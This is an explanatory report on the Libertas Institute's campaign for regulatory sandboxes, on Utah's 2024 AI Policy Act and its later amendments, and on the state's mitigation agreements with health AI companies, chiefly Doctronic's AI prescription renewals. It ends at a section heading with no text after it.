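# The Libertas Institute and Utah's Regulatory Sandbox for AI

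## What is the Libertas Institute, and how did it come to champion regulatory sandboxes?

The Libertas Institute is a libertarian think tank in Lehi, Utah. Since the late 2010s it has campaigned for regulatory sandboxes, programmes that let a business test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with some rules waived or relaxed. In 2021 Utah became the first American state to open a sandbox to businesses of every kind, and in 2024 it applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. Libertas played a large part in the 2021 law, but its role in the AI law has to be judged on separate evidence.

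Connor Boyack, a political activist and author, founded the Libertas Institute in December 2011 and is still its president. He introduced it the following July in the institute's press release *New Public Policy Institute Founded in Utah* (2012), which listed its concerns as individual liberty, private property and free enterprise. The institute belongs to the State Policy Network, a national association of conservative and libertarian think tanks that work on state policy. SourceWatch's *Libertas Institute*, an entry in a wiki critical of the network, lists it as a member. The network has also made Libertas a finalist for one of its awards, but praise from a network it belongs to is not independent.

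The Libertas Network announced a reorganisation that made it the parent charity for several ventures. One of them, Libertas Utah, develops new policies in its home state. The name "Libertas Institute" now refers only to a national think tank that helps legislators and allied groups elsewhere copy those policies. The Network also has a publishing arm, runs markets for child entrepreneurs and publishes the Tuttle Twins, Boyack's libertarian books for children.

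Libertas has grown fast. ProPublica's *Libertas Network*, a digest of the charity's tax filings, shows revenue of $30,752 in 2012 and $15.1 million in 2024. In 2025 revenue reached about $23 million, and the staff numbered 72. Donations made up 42 per cent of the 2024 total, and "program services", or income from the charity's own activities, made up 50.4 per cent. Sales of the Tuttle Twins books probably fall under program services, which rose from $1.5 million in 2019 to $8.0 million in 2020. The digest doesn't list book sales separately, but if they do fall under that heading, they made up at most about half of revenue in 2024.

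### The argument from a failed warranty company

Trainer, in *Utah's Regulatory Sandbox*, traces the idea to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which opened the first sandbox in 2016, mainly for financial start-ups. Libertas usually argues for it with a more local example, that of Alex Carter, who in 2017 started Otmo, which offered car owners a cooperative substitute for an extended warranty. According to the Libertas Institute's *Groundbreaking Regulatory Sandbox Law Scaling Across the Country*, Carter asked the regulators how he should operate, but they did not know and sent him a cease-and-desist order. He closed the business. The State Policy Network adds that he had invested $250,000 and that officials wrongly called his service insurance.

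Carter's own description is less favorable to his case. Empey's slides for Kansas legislators, *Regulatory Sandboxes*, quote him as saying that the insurance department found "we weren't complying with the regulations to be a warranty company". None of these accounts includes the department's side, which was presumably that people who pay into a repair pool need some assurance that it can pay out.

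Boyack complains more broadly that the state punishes first and fixes the law later. He reminded the Deseret News that Uber and Lyft drivers ran up thousands of dollars in tickets before Utah's legislators adjusted the rules. Carter, unlike a large company, could not hire lobbyists and lawyers to get through that period. A sandbox lifts the penalties for breaking a few named rules first, and uses the trial period to find out whether those rules were doing any good. Rees Empey, who takes Libertas's policies to other states, told a Kansas House committee that the sandbox office finally passes its findings to agencies and the legislature, which can then reform or repeal the rule (Empey, 2025). Without that step a sandbox only grants exemptions, and much of the argument over Utah's programme is about whether the step happens.

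### Three narrow sandboxes and a universal one

Utah's first regulatory sandbox was for financial technology. The governor signed HB 378 on 25 March 2019, and the law let firms test financial products on Utah residents for 24 months without a licence, according to the law firm Orrick's bulletin *Utah creates regulatory sandbox* (2019). HB 402 created an insurance sandbox in 2020, passing the House 58 to 11 and the Senate 27 to 1, according to the Libertas Institute's *HB 402*. Libertas argued publicly for both bills. After the 2020 session, it wrote that it had been encouraging legislators and regulators to adopt sandboxes. That claim is plausible, but for these two laws it relies on Libertas's own account.

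The sandbox for legal services originated outside Libertas. ABA Journal's *How Utah's judicial and state bar officials worked together for regulatory reform* traces it to a talk that Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor, gave to judges and court administrators from western states in May 2018. Justice Constandinos Himonas of the Utah Supreme Court and John Lund, then president of the state bar, took up her proposal and led a working group on it, and the court approved a pilot in August 2020. The article does not mention Libertas. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah’s Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, credit the design largely to a model that their own research institute at the University of Denver published in 2019.

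Libertas now lists the court system among the sandboxes it helped Utah create. In 2020, however, it commended the court's decision and credited "previous work" only with the financial and insurance laws. Libertas analyst Molly Davis also praised the decision in a newspaper column after the court had acted (Davis, 2020). On this evidence, Libertas supported the legal sandbox, but its later claim to have helped create it goes too far.

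Libertas has a much stronger claim to the universal sandbox. According to the State Policy Network, Libertas brought the idea to one of the network's workshops, left with a plan for a three-year campaign and finished in two, because the pandemic had legislators looking for ways to help struggling businesses. Representative Cory Maloy, a Republican from Lehi, sponsored the bill, HB 217. The best evidence of Libertas's role comes from an opponent, Gehrke (2021), who called the bill "the product of the libertarian Libertas Institute" in *Utah takes big step on deregulation*, a worried column in the *Salt Lake Tribune*. He also named other backers, including the governor, the House speaker and the Salt Lake Chamber.

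No legislator voted against HB 217. Gehrke complained that none had asked a question about it, though the Deseret News reported that Representative Brian King had raised the risk of fraud in committee. The legislature was expanding a programme that businesses had barely used. *What is a 'regulatory sandbox'?* (Dudley, 2021) reports a state official's claim that nobody had applied under any of the three earlier sandboxes. The official was wrong about the legal sandbox, which had admitted its first five applicants the previous year, but Gehrke also found that no business had used the financial one. Governor Spencer Cox signed HB 217 on 22 March 2021. A year later, Maloy's HB 243 merged the financial and insurance sandboxes into the universal one, according to the Libertas Institute's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Your State*. The courts still run the legal sandbox separately.

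### How a firm gets in, and out

HB 217 set up the Office of Regulatory Relief, within the governor's economic development office, to run the universal sandbox. The rules are in the Utah Code's *Utah Office of Regulatory Relief* (2021), which the legislature has amended several times. A firm of any size or age can apply if it comes under Utah's jurisdiction, has a physical or virtual location in the state and offers something innovative. The definition of innovation is broad enough to include a new use of existing technology. The sandbox excludes securities. The applicant has to list each law it wants set aside, describe the harm each law guards against, and explain how it would protect customers if the trial failed.

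Within five business days of receiving a complete application, the office sends it to the agencies that regulate the business and publishes the laws involved. Each agency then has 30 days, or 35 if it asks for more time, to report on the likely harm and recommend for or against approval. An agency that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. The application next goes to an advisory committee of four business representatives, three people from regulatory agencies and two legislators. The office's director makes the decision, and a rejected applicant cannot appeal. After the director's preliminary approval, an agency that recommended against the application can still block it if the agency explains in writing why approval would put the public at substantial risk or cost taxpayers unreasonably.

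The director can waive statutes as well as agency rules, but not federal law, state taxes, or any law whose suspension would stop an injured customer from seeking restitution. A waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended by up to 12 more. During that time, neither prosecutors nor state agencies can pursue the firm over the waived laws. The firm must still obey every other law, and customers can still sue it. Customers must be Utah residents, and before they buy, the firm must tell them that the product is being tested, that it may not work as intended, and where they can complain. The firm must report to the office each quarter and disclose any harm to a consumer, and the office can expel it from the sandbox at any time for any reason.

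When the period ends, ordinary law applies again, even if the trial went well. The firm files a final report within 30 days, and the agencies then have another 30 days to recommend reforms. The legislature must still pass a law to change a statute permanently.

### Few takers, and two repair bills

In the year to September 2022 the office received only seven applications and admitted two firms, according to the *Office of Regulatory Relief Annual Report* by its director, Ishihara (2022). One was Homie Title, a title insurance company with an affiliated real estate brokerage. It won relief from a rule requiring title companies to get at least 30 per cent of their business from unaffiliated sources. By September it had completed 1,202 closings and estimated that it had saved customers about $12 million. That is almost $10,000 a closing, but Ishihara offered no comparison with what the same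 customers would have paid under the rule. The other was TowPro, whose software sends tow trucks to accidents. It needed relief from limits on towing fees.

Eight businesses applied to the sandbox in fiscal year 2024, and none were admitted (Ishihara, 2025, *Utah Office of Regulatory Relief Annual Report*). The office referred three to other agencies or industry contacts, and a hemp refiner's request conflicted with federal drug law. A wedding venue in Heber Valley wanted to avoid paying to widen a road where several crashes had already happened.

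The office refused only one applicant outright that year, DeSure Insurance, and the refusal complicates the Otmo story because DeSure's plan was cost-sharing much like Carter's. Members would keep money in digital wallets, and each time a member died, the company would take a small sum from the wallets to pay the family. The state's Insurance Department responded that Utah law defines insurance as spreading a risk of loss across a group, that federal law prohibited the plan, and that the plan did not protect consumers. The office ended the year with no firms in the sandbox and no laws it wanted changed. Citizen Portal's *Utah's Regulatory Sandbox Update Highlights Successes and Future Innovations* (2025), a machine-written summary of a legislative hearing that September, puts the total to date at two graduates and more than 20 other businesses helped.

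Empey counts that help as a success in itself, since some firms learn that they can operate legally without a waiver or an expensive lawyer. But Libertas wanted more firms in the programme, and in 2024 it backed two bills to fix it. In *HB 91*, the Libertas Institute objected that agencies could veto applications "just like they would" if the company had approached them directly, which it said defeated the purpose. It also wanted more industry expertise on the advisory committee and a requirement that agencies propose reforms in response to participants' reports. As drafted, the bill would have given the committee the final say. The Libertas Institute later acknowledged that the veto had survived, though agencies now had to give written reasons for using it and respond to participants' quarterly reports.

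The Libertas Institute supported HB 282 in its *Libertas Legislation Tracker* because the office would "go beyond waivers" and look for bad rules itself. The office must now study the laws of at least two industries a year and recommend changes that would not put the public at high risk. HB 282 may prove the more useful of the two bills because the office has so few participants to learn from.

It is doubtful that the veto was keeping good firms out. Ishihara's two reports describe four refusals, three of them on an agency's recommendation. One of those three was DeSure, and another was a cryptocurrency firm that was asking the state to regulate it. The third, a Nordic-style bathhouse that objected to rules written for public swimming pools, is the sort of case Libertas had in mind, but even there the health department suggested a local variance as an alternative.

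### Who gains from a waiver

A firm with a waiver can do things its competitors cannot. American Action Forum's *Utah Regulatory Sandbox Proposal Is First of its Kind* (2021) is favourable overall, but it quotes Brian Knight of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, on this problem. Knight says no firm will apply unless it gains something, yet "any benefit to one firm in a market may be a disadvantage" to its rivals.

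Homie's application turned this into a real dispute. The 30 per cent rule was part of a compromise that legislators had brokered between real estate brokerages and title companies three years earlier. Gehrke (2022), in *Utah’s regulatory ‘sandbox’ is more like a black box*, reported that the Utah Land Title Association had written to the governor to protest. Its leaders saw nothing innovative in Homie's business and thought a waiver would break the compromise. They were also angry that the office was considering the request in secret. The office must now publish the rules it is considering waiving. On fairness, the statute requires the office to count it in an applicant's favour if a competitor is already in the sandbox. This helps rivals willing to apply but, as American Action Forum pointed out, not those that stay out.

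Libertas is aware of this objection. Empey's Kansas slides list "Government Discrimination" among the challenges, which seems to refer to it. Libertas answers in part that a universal sandbox is fairer than "picking winners and losers on an industry-by-industry basis". That is true, but the title companies objected to a firm in their own industry. The better answer is that the privilege is temporary and everyone can benefit from what regulators learn. In its guide for applicants, Libertas promises that regulators will take the results to the legislature "to solve the regulatory issue for good". Yet when it argued for HB 91, Libertas admitted that this link between trials and legislation had been missing. Firms wanted to know what would follow a successful trial, and the answer so far had been "Make your own case to legislators."

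TowPro is the best evidence that a sandbox trial can lead to a change in the law. Its trial covered more than 3,700 tows, and the results contributed to a change in state law in 2023, according to the Utah Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity's *Office of Regulatory Relief* (2025). Homie provides weaker evidence. Ishihara made no recommendation on the 30 per cent rule in 2022, and his report for fiscal 2024 proposed no permanent change to any law. While Homie's waiver was in effect, title companies that wanted the same freedom had to apply for their own waivers.

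## What did Utah's 2024 AI law create, and what part did Libertas play?

Utah's AI Policy Act, SB 149, holds businesses responsible for what they tell consumers through generative AI and requires some of them to disclose that they are using it. It also created an office that studies AI and can relax other state rules for individual companies. The office's agreements with companies look a lot like a regulatory sandbox, but the officials behind the law have credited others, not Libertas, with the idea.

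### Blaming the chatbot is no defence

SB 149 covers AI systems that are trained on data, interact with people by text, audio or images, and produce unscripted, human-like output with little or no human oversight. The final text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), bars a business that breaks one of Utah's consumer protection laws from defending itself by saying that the AI made the false statement or committed the act. The slides for the House committee hearing, the Utah Legislature's *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), give the example of an AI consultancy that could not blame its system for generating an advertisement with a prohibited likeness of a famous person. SB 149 also added a section to the criminal code under which a person can be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the help of generative AI or intentionally prompt generative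 AI to commit it.

The consumer rule probably changed less than it seems to, because deceiving customers was already illegal, whatever tool a business used. A supplier commits the deceptive practices on Utah's statutory list only by acting "knowingly or intentionally", and the bill does not settle whether a supplier knows what its chatbot has made up.

The disclosure duties depend on who is using the AI. An ordinary business must tell customers they are dealing with AI only if they ask. The slides give the example of someone who gets a text message from the retailer REI with a financing offer and isn't sure whether a person sent it. People in occupations that the Department of Commerce licenses or certifies, such as mental health therapists, must disclose the AI without being asked, either aloud at the start of a conversation or in an electronic message before a written exchange. They must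 still meet every requirement of their occupation. Disclosure alone therefore doesn't allow a company to offer therapy by chatbot, which gives it a reason to seek a mitigation agreement.

The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation of these rules. It can also sue, and a judge can issue an injunction, make the business give up money it gained from the violation, and direct that money to the people it injured. A business that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation.

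IAPP's *Utah brings gen AI into consumer protection realm with bill passage*, a report for privacy professionals, said the law "does little to regulate the technology itself". SB 149 does not restrict how companies build or train models, and one section makes development slightly easier. That section amends Utah's consumer privacy law to count synthetic data, meaning data generated by algorithms or statistical models that contains no personal data, as "deidentified". Most of the privacy law's protections apply to personal data, which excludes deidentified data.

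### An office with a research agenda

SB 149 placed the AI office in the Department of Commerce, whose executive director appoints the office's head. The office runs the learning laboratory, a research programme. The office first sets a "learning agenda", a short list of questions about AI, and may consult agencies, companies and universities when choosing the questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* describes these as topics "where the technology is moving faster than the law".

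Under the 2024 text, the office could then invite companies to take part or accept their applications. It had to consider how useful a company's technology and expertise would be to the agenda, and agree benchmarks with the companies it admitted. By 30 November each year, it must report its findings and any laws it recommends to a legislative committee. Libertas had complained that the universal sandbox lacked this link between trials and legislation. The AI programme included it from the start, and the office can recommend a law even if no company has asked for relief.

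### What a mitigation agreement can change

A company in the learning laboratory could apply for "regulatory mitigation", which the Utah Legislature defined in 2024 by listing what an agreement could cover:

- when the company may have to pay restitution to users
- the terms of any "cure period", meaning time to fix a violation before penalties apply
- any reduction in civil fines during the trial
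- other terms "tailored to identified issues" of the technology.

Waivers were evidently part of the plan, although the list does not mention an outright waiver. Under another section, participants must meet every legal requirement "not expressly waived or modified" by their agreement, and the slides for legislators listed "limited exemptions from law" as a possible part of mitigation.

To qualify, a company must show that it has the expertise to develop and test the product responsibly and enough money to meet its obligations during the test. It needs an effective plan to monitor and minimise the risks, and the test must be suitably limited in scale, scope and duration. The product must also offer potentially substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement. That is a low bar, since almost any benefit may outweigh a risk that nobody has measured yet.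 Much therefore depends on how strictly the office interprets "may outweigh".

The company signs the agreement with the AI office and with the agencies whose rules are at issue. It sets out the safeguards and any limits on the number and type of users or on where the company can operate. Under the 2024 law, the agreement lasted up to 12 months, and the company could request one 12-month extension if it did so at least 30 days before the end. The company had to immediately report any consumer harm, privacy breach or unauthorised use of data. The office can remove a company at any time and for any reason, and a company that breaks the law or the agreement faces the usual civil and criminal penalties. The state accepts no liability for damage and does not endorse the product.

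Much of this matches the universal sandbox, including the time limits and the power to expel a firm at will. But SB 149 set no deadline for agencies to object. The relevant agencies have to sign a mitigation agreement, so any one of them can presumably block it by refusing. Libertas was trying to remove a similar veto from the universal sandbox in the same legislative session. The AI law was looser than the universal sandbox on restitution because it left the timing to negotiation.

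### How the bill was made and passed

SB 149 came from a task force that its two sponsors, Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss, assembled in June 2023. According to TechBuzz News (2024), the task force's members were legislative leaders, AI entrepreneurs, academic researchers and executive branch officials, including Margaret Busse, who runs the Department of Commerce. They consulted AI experts in Utah and abroad and chose three goals: to foster innovation, protect citizens, and "observe and learn". Busse helped Cullimore present the bill to committees in both chambers.

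No legislator voted against the bill at any stage. Its official history, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), shows that the Senate passed it 26 to 0 on 13 February. The House passed it 73 to 0 on 28 February, with two members absent, less than seven minutes after taking it up for its final reading. Governor Cox signed it on 13 March, and it took effect on 1 May. The chapter creating the AI office and the learning laboratory was due to expire on 1 May 2025, but the disclosure duties had no end date.

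### The evidence on Libertas

There is no evidence that the Libertas Institute campaigned for SB 149. In its tracker for the 2024 session, it took positions on nearly 70 bills, including several on privacy and social media. It supported HB 91 and HB 282, the two bills on the universal sandbox, but did not list SB 149.

No one spoke for Libertas at either committee hearing. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes Senate Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024) list six public speakers: four heads of small technology companies, a vice president of the Salt Lake Chamber and a strategist from Intermountain Health, a hospital group. Dave Barney, one of the four, headed ElizaChat, a start-up that was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers and later became the first company to apply for mitigation. He also spoke at the House hearing on 20 February. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes House Economic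 Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2024) list seven speakers at that hearing. None gave Libertas as an affiliation, although two gave no affiliation.

Libertas's director of government affairs, Jason Chipman, was at the legislature that afternoon. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes House Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024) record him speaking for a bill on occupational licences for military personnel. That committee was also due to meet at four o'clock, so he may have had to choose between hearings.

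Silence at a hearing is weak evidence because Libertas often takes a position on a bill without testifying. It opposed a short-term rental bill that came up earlier in the meeting Chipman attended, but the minutes list no Libertas speaker on that bill. The tracker is better evidence because it records positions whether or not anyone testified. But Libertas does not claim that the tracker covers every bill, and a think tank can also talk to a sponsor privately.

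Later accounts do not explain Libertas's part in the law either. Cox and Busse (2025), in *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, name the two sponsors, Cullimore and Moss, and say that the state developed the law with "leaders from industry, academia, and government". The State of Utah's *About the Initiative* calls the law a pioneering effort led by the two men. *Communications and Technology* (2024), from ALEC, a conservative body that drafts model bills for state legislators, also credits them.

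Libertas had a good opportunity to claim some credit for Utah's law in March 2025, when Rees Empey described the institute's work on sandboxes to a Kansas Senate committee. Empey (2025) counted four universal sandboxes and eleven industry-specific ones across the country, and mentioned bills in Congress for sandboxes on AI in banking. He did not mention SB 149 or Utah's AI office.

Libertas may still have influenced the law indirectly. By 2024, its campaign for the universal sandbox had helped make Utah's legislators familiar with the idea of waiving rules for a supervised trial. The similar time limits and the power to expel a firm for any reason also suggest borrowing, but these are obvious terms for any temporary exemption, and regulators elsewhere had been running sandboxes since 2016. The word "sandbox" does not appear in SB 149 or the slides.

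The design also differs from what Libertas recommends. Empey told the Kansas senators that businesses like having a sandbox office to guide them, "especially when the sandbox is housed outside of any regulatory agency". Utah put its AI office inside the department that licenses occupations and enforces consumer protection law. Libertas's earlier work probably made SB 149 easier to pass, but nothing found so far shows that Libertas helped write the bill or lobbied for it.

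### Narrower disclosure and a later end date

The legislature has since passed four bills that amend or build on SB 149. Libertas has no known position on any of them, although its trackers for 2025 and 2026 may contain one.

In 2025, SB 226 replaced the original disclosure rules with narrower ones. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), a business still has to tell customers whether they are dealing with AI, but only if they make a "clear and unambiguous" request. Licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in a "high-risk" interaction. An interaction is high-risk if the AI collects sensitive information, such as health or financial data, or gives personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. Financial, legal, medical and mental health advice all qualify, and the Division of Consumer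 Protection can add other uses by rule.

SB 226 also created a safe harbour, under which the state cannot penalise anyone for breaking the disclosure rules if the AI itself makes clear, at the outset and throughout the interaction, that it is AI or is not human. For many companies, a permanent label on the chatbot will be simpler than working out which conversations are high-risk. If they choose the label, customers may get more disclosure than the narrower duties require. SB 226 did not change the fines or the rule against blaming the AI.

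SB 226 alone narrowed the 2024 law's disclosure rules, although Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) describes SB 226 and SB 332 together as doing so. SB 332 only moves the expiry of the AI office and learning laboratory from 1 May 2025 to 1 July 2027 (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Revisions*, 2025), a change that SB 226 also made. Both bills would normally have taken effect on 7 May, six days after the office was due to close, so each allowed the new date to apply as soon as the governor signed, provided that two-thirds of each chamber had voted for the bill.

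### From the first study to a chatbot law

The AI office opened in July 2024 and made mental health its first subject. TechBuzz News reported that Busse said at the launch that chatbots had created "regulatory gray areas". She wanted to know which chatbot activities should require a licence, and how to protect the intimate information people share with chatbots.

The learning laboratory consulted hundreds of people, according to Cox and Busse, and its report recommended legal protection for developers who followed best practices, guidance for professionals who used AI tools, and stronger safeguards for consumers, especially limits on data sales and targeted advertising. Moss then sponsored HB 452, which Cox and Busse say put the recommendations into law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025) dates the bill's enactment to 25 March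 2025, less than nine months after the office opened.

HB 452 bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from sharing users' data without authorisation, restricts advertising, and requires suppliers to tell users they are dealing with AI. A supplier can defeat a claim by proving that it adopted and followed a detailed compliance policy, which the law treats as an "affirmative defence". MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* calls the law a targeted follow-up to the AI Policy Act. HB 452 is the clearest case so far of the learning laboratory doing what SB 149 intended. However, the recommendations came mainly from consultation, so the law does not test the other half of the design, in which a company's trial under relaxed rules produces the evidence for a new law.

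Cox and Busse write that "libertarian groups" were among the bill's supporters. Libertas is an obvious candidate, but they name no group.

### The 2026 rewrite

HB 320, which took effect on 6 May 2026, made the largest changes to the AI office's powers. Representative Paul Cutler sponsored the bill in the House, and Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate (Utah Legislature, 2026). The amended *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (Utah Legislature, 2024) now states explicitly that a mitigation agreement lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede" it. The new definition no longer mentions restitution, though an agreement can still include other terms suited to the product.

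HB 320 also introduced the "joint interpretation agreement", in which the office and the relevant agency tell a company how an existing law applies to its product. This puts in writing the kind of guidance that Empey counts among the successes of sandboxes. Courts, publicly funded schools and universities, and local governments can now also be parties to either kind of agreement.

A company no longer has to join the learning laboratory before it seeks relief, and the law no longer ties the choice of participants to the learning agenda. This opens the programme to more companies but weakens the link between the exemptions the state grants and the questions it is trying to answer. The office can now extend an agreement twice, for a total of three years, compared with a maximum of two years in the universal sandbox.

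The office must now audit each company regularly while its agreement is in force, and every agreement must specify what the company will disclose to consumers. But HB 320 repealed the requirement that companies report harm and privacy breaches immediately, and did not add an equivalent duty elsewhere in the chapter. The office can still include one in its rules or in each agreement. HB 320 did not change the expiry date, so the AI office and its programmes will end on 1 July 2027 unless the legislature extends them again.

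## How has Utah's AI sandbox worked in practice, and what do its critics say?

Between December 2024 and October 2026, Utah signed mitigation agreements with at least seven companies, all in health. The best documented agreement lets an AI system renew prescriptions. Officials heard of no serious harm in the first months, but a doctor was checking every renewal then, and nobody has yet shown that patients are better off.

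### From first conversation to final report

A company can apply if it uses AI, has or wants customers in Utah, and would benefit from relief from a state rule. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps, written with health care in mind. After an informal conversation, the applicant sends a proposal of 2 to 10 pages and meets the office to discuss it. The applicant then submits an extended proposal, usually 20 to 50 pages, covering the product's clinical scope, technical design and risk management plan. Office staff read it first, then send it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. After another meeting, the company demonstrates the product and hands over its privacy policy, customer terms and insurance policy. At this point, staff can "red-team" the product, or deliberately try to make it fail. The two sides then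 negotiate and sign an agreement.

The office scores proposals against a rubric, but applicants don't have to satisfy every item, and a concrete promise to add a safeguard later can be enough. That is reasonable when the safeguard only matters in a later phase, but less so when it would protect the first patients.

According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no trial goes ahead unless the agency that regulates the field also signs. In health care, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

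Once the product is in use, the company sends the office data every month and meets staff to discuss it. The office also expects a public report each quarter, including how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other. By the end of the eleventh month, the company reports on safety, benefits and lessons learned, and can ask for an extension or a change in the law. Within 30 days of its agreement ending, Doctronic, the company that renews prescriptions, must also file a final report covering any harm to users, complaints and lawsuits.

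### Seven agreements, all in health

The date of the first agreement, with ElizaChat, comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. Government Technology dates the second, with Dentacor, to May 2025. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported the Legion Health agreement in April 2026. Three more agreements followed by October, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026). In the table, "probably" marks an inference from what the product does.

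| Company | Date | What the AI does | What the state relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Signed 2 December 2024 | Talks with teenagers about mental wellness | Penalties, for 30 days, if the app strays into licensed therapy |
| Dentacor | May 2025 | Helps diagnose dental conditions from X-rays | Probably limits on who may make a dental diagnosis |
| Doctronic | Signed October 2025 | Renews common prescriptions | Licensing and telehealth rules |
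| Legion Health | By April 2026 | Renews some psychiatric prescriptions | Licensing rules |
| August AI | By October 2026 | Renews existing prescriptions | Probably licensing rules |
| Nolla Health | By October 2026 | Diagnoses and treats milder acne | Probably rules on diagnosis and prescribing |
| Expect Fitness | By October 2026 | Assesses patients and provides physical therapy exercises | Probably rules on physical therapy |

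The sandbox is open to any regulated field. The state's AI office says health dominates because the state regulates it heavily and the old rules did not anticipate what AI can now do. Demand is stronger than it was for the universal sandbox. In *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah slide deck for the medical licensing board, the office asked for help with about 40 new proposals.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

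Doctronic runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its contract was signed in October 2025, though the Utah Office of AI Policy published it as the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The service went live that December, according to the Deseret News (2026).

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or prescription label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. The chatbot then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The AI cannot prescribe a new medicine or change a dose, and the patient or the pharmacist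 can ask for a doctor to take over.

The original list had 192 medicines, according to the law firm Polsinelli's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. It included treatments for asthma, high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Controlled substances are excluded. The office later removed two drugs: butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

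Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Under the agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce that rule against Doctronic for renewals on the list. The agreement also relaxes several telehealth duties, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The division will not discipline doctors merely for being named as the prescriber when they rely on the AI, as long as they don't deal directly with the patient or another health care provider.

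Human review was to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would check each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would check every decision afterwards, and after that they would review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The office has since tightened the first phase, and each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance to the second. The office must also approve the move.

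The contract names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Legion's later agreement does set them. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's AI more than 98 per cent of the time in the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent in the next 1,000. This is an improvement, because a company that misses a set number cannot argue afterwards that its results were good enough.

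Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm to a patient's health that it learns of. It remains fully responsible for its system and must cover the state's losses from claims over its work. Injured patients keep all their legal remedies. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports this part of the design, arguing that defining responsibility in advance lets clinicians take part without risking their licences while patients stay protected.

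That is mostly right, but the AI office overstates the protection. It tells the public that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Yet Doctronic's contract suspends professional discipline for the named prescriber when the AI has made the decision and the doctor has had no contact with the patient. A patient can still sue, but the doctor has less reason to be careful without the threat of losing a licence.

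ElizaChat received a much smaller concession than Doctronic, whose agreement permits an act that the law reserves for professionals. ElizaChat's agreement mostly limits the penalty for a mistake. Its app, which schools can offer to students, covers relationships, emotions and personal goals, according to TechBuzz News (2024). The company asked for time to fix the problem if a conversation drifted into therapy by accident, not for permission to provide therapy without a licence, and the state gave it 30 days. In return, it agreed to protect students' data and refer severe cases to trusted adults. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, said in Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* that the company was sharing data with the state and that the office had learned from it. There are no known published results from ElizaChat or Dentacor.

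### What the early figures measure

About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy published a progress note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incident from the company or the public. Where doctors had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside red team had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

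*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI and the reviewing doctors agreed 91 per cent of the time at first and 97 per cent after a secondary review, the only such figures that have surfaced. Yesil, a doctor, warns that agreement shows the AI is following the protocol but does not prove that patients avoid harm. If the two companies count agreement in the same way, even 97 per cent would be too low for Legion to leave its first phase.

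According to the office's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the AI tended to be too cautious. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, because doctors differ about renewals. But it only compares reviewers. The trial has no comparison group of similar patients who renewed through their own doctors over the same months, so it cannot show whether Doctronic's patients miss fewer doses or suffer more side effects.

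The numbers are also too small to reveal rare harms. If one renewal in a thousand caused a serious injury, there would be a 78 per cent chance that none of the first 250 did. In that phase, a doctor could also stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so a clean record would reflect the doctor's review as well as the AI's decisions. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, although the company expected to move to automated renewals soon.

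The office admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefits. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories, and some pharmacists found the service convenient. The office planned to measure most benefits in later phases, once it knew more about safety. Studying safety first is a sensible way to protect patients, but it means the case for the trial still depends largely on Doctronic's original argument about doctor shortages and the time renewals take.

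The public can read the agreements, and the office has posted summaries of Doctronic's reports. Outsiders would need the individual decisions, with patients' identities removed, to check the agreement rates themselves. The office now says auditing firms and academic health organisations review such records for the newer acne and physical therapy trials.

### The doctors who learned of it from the news

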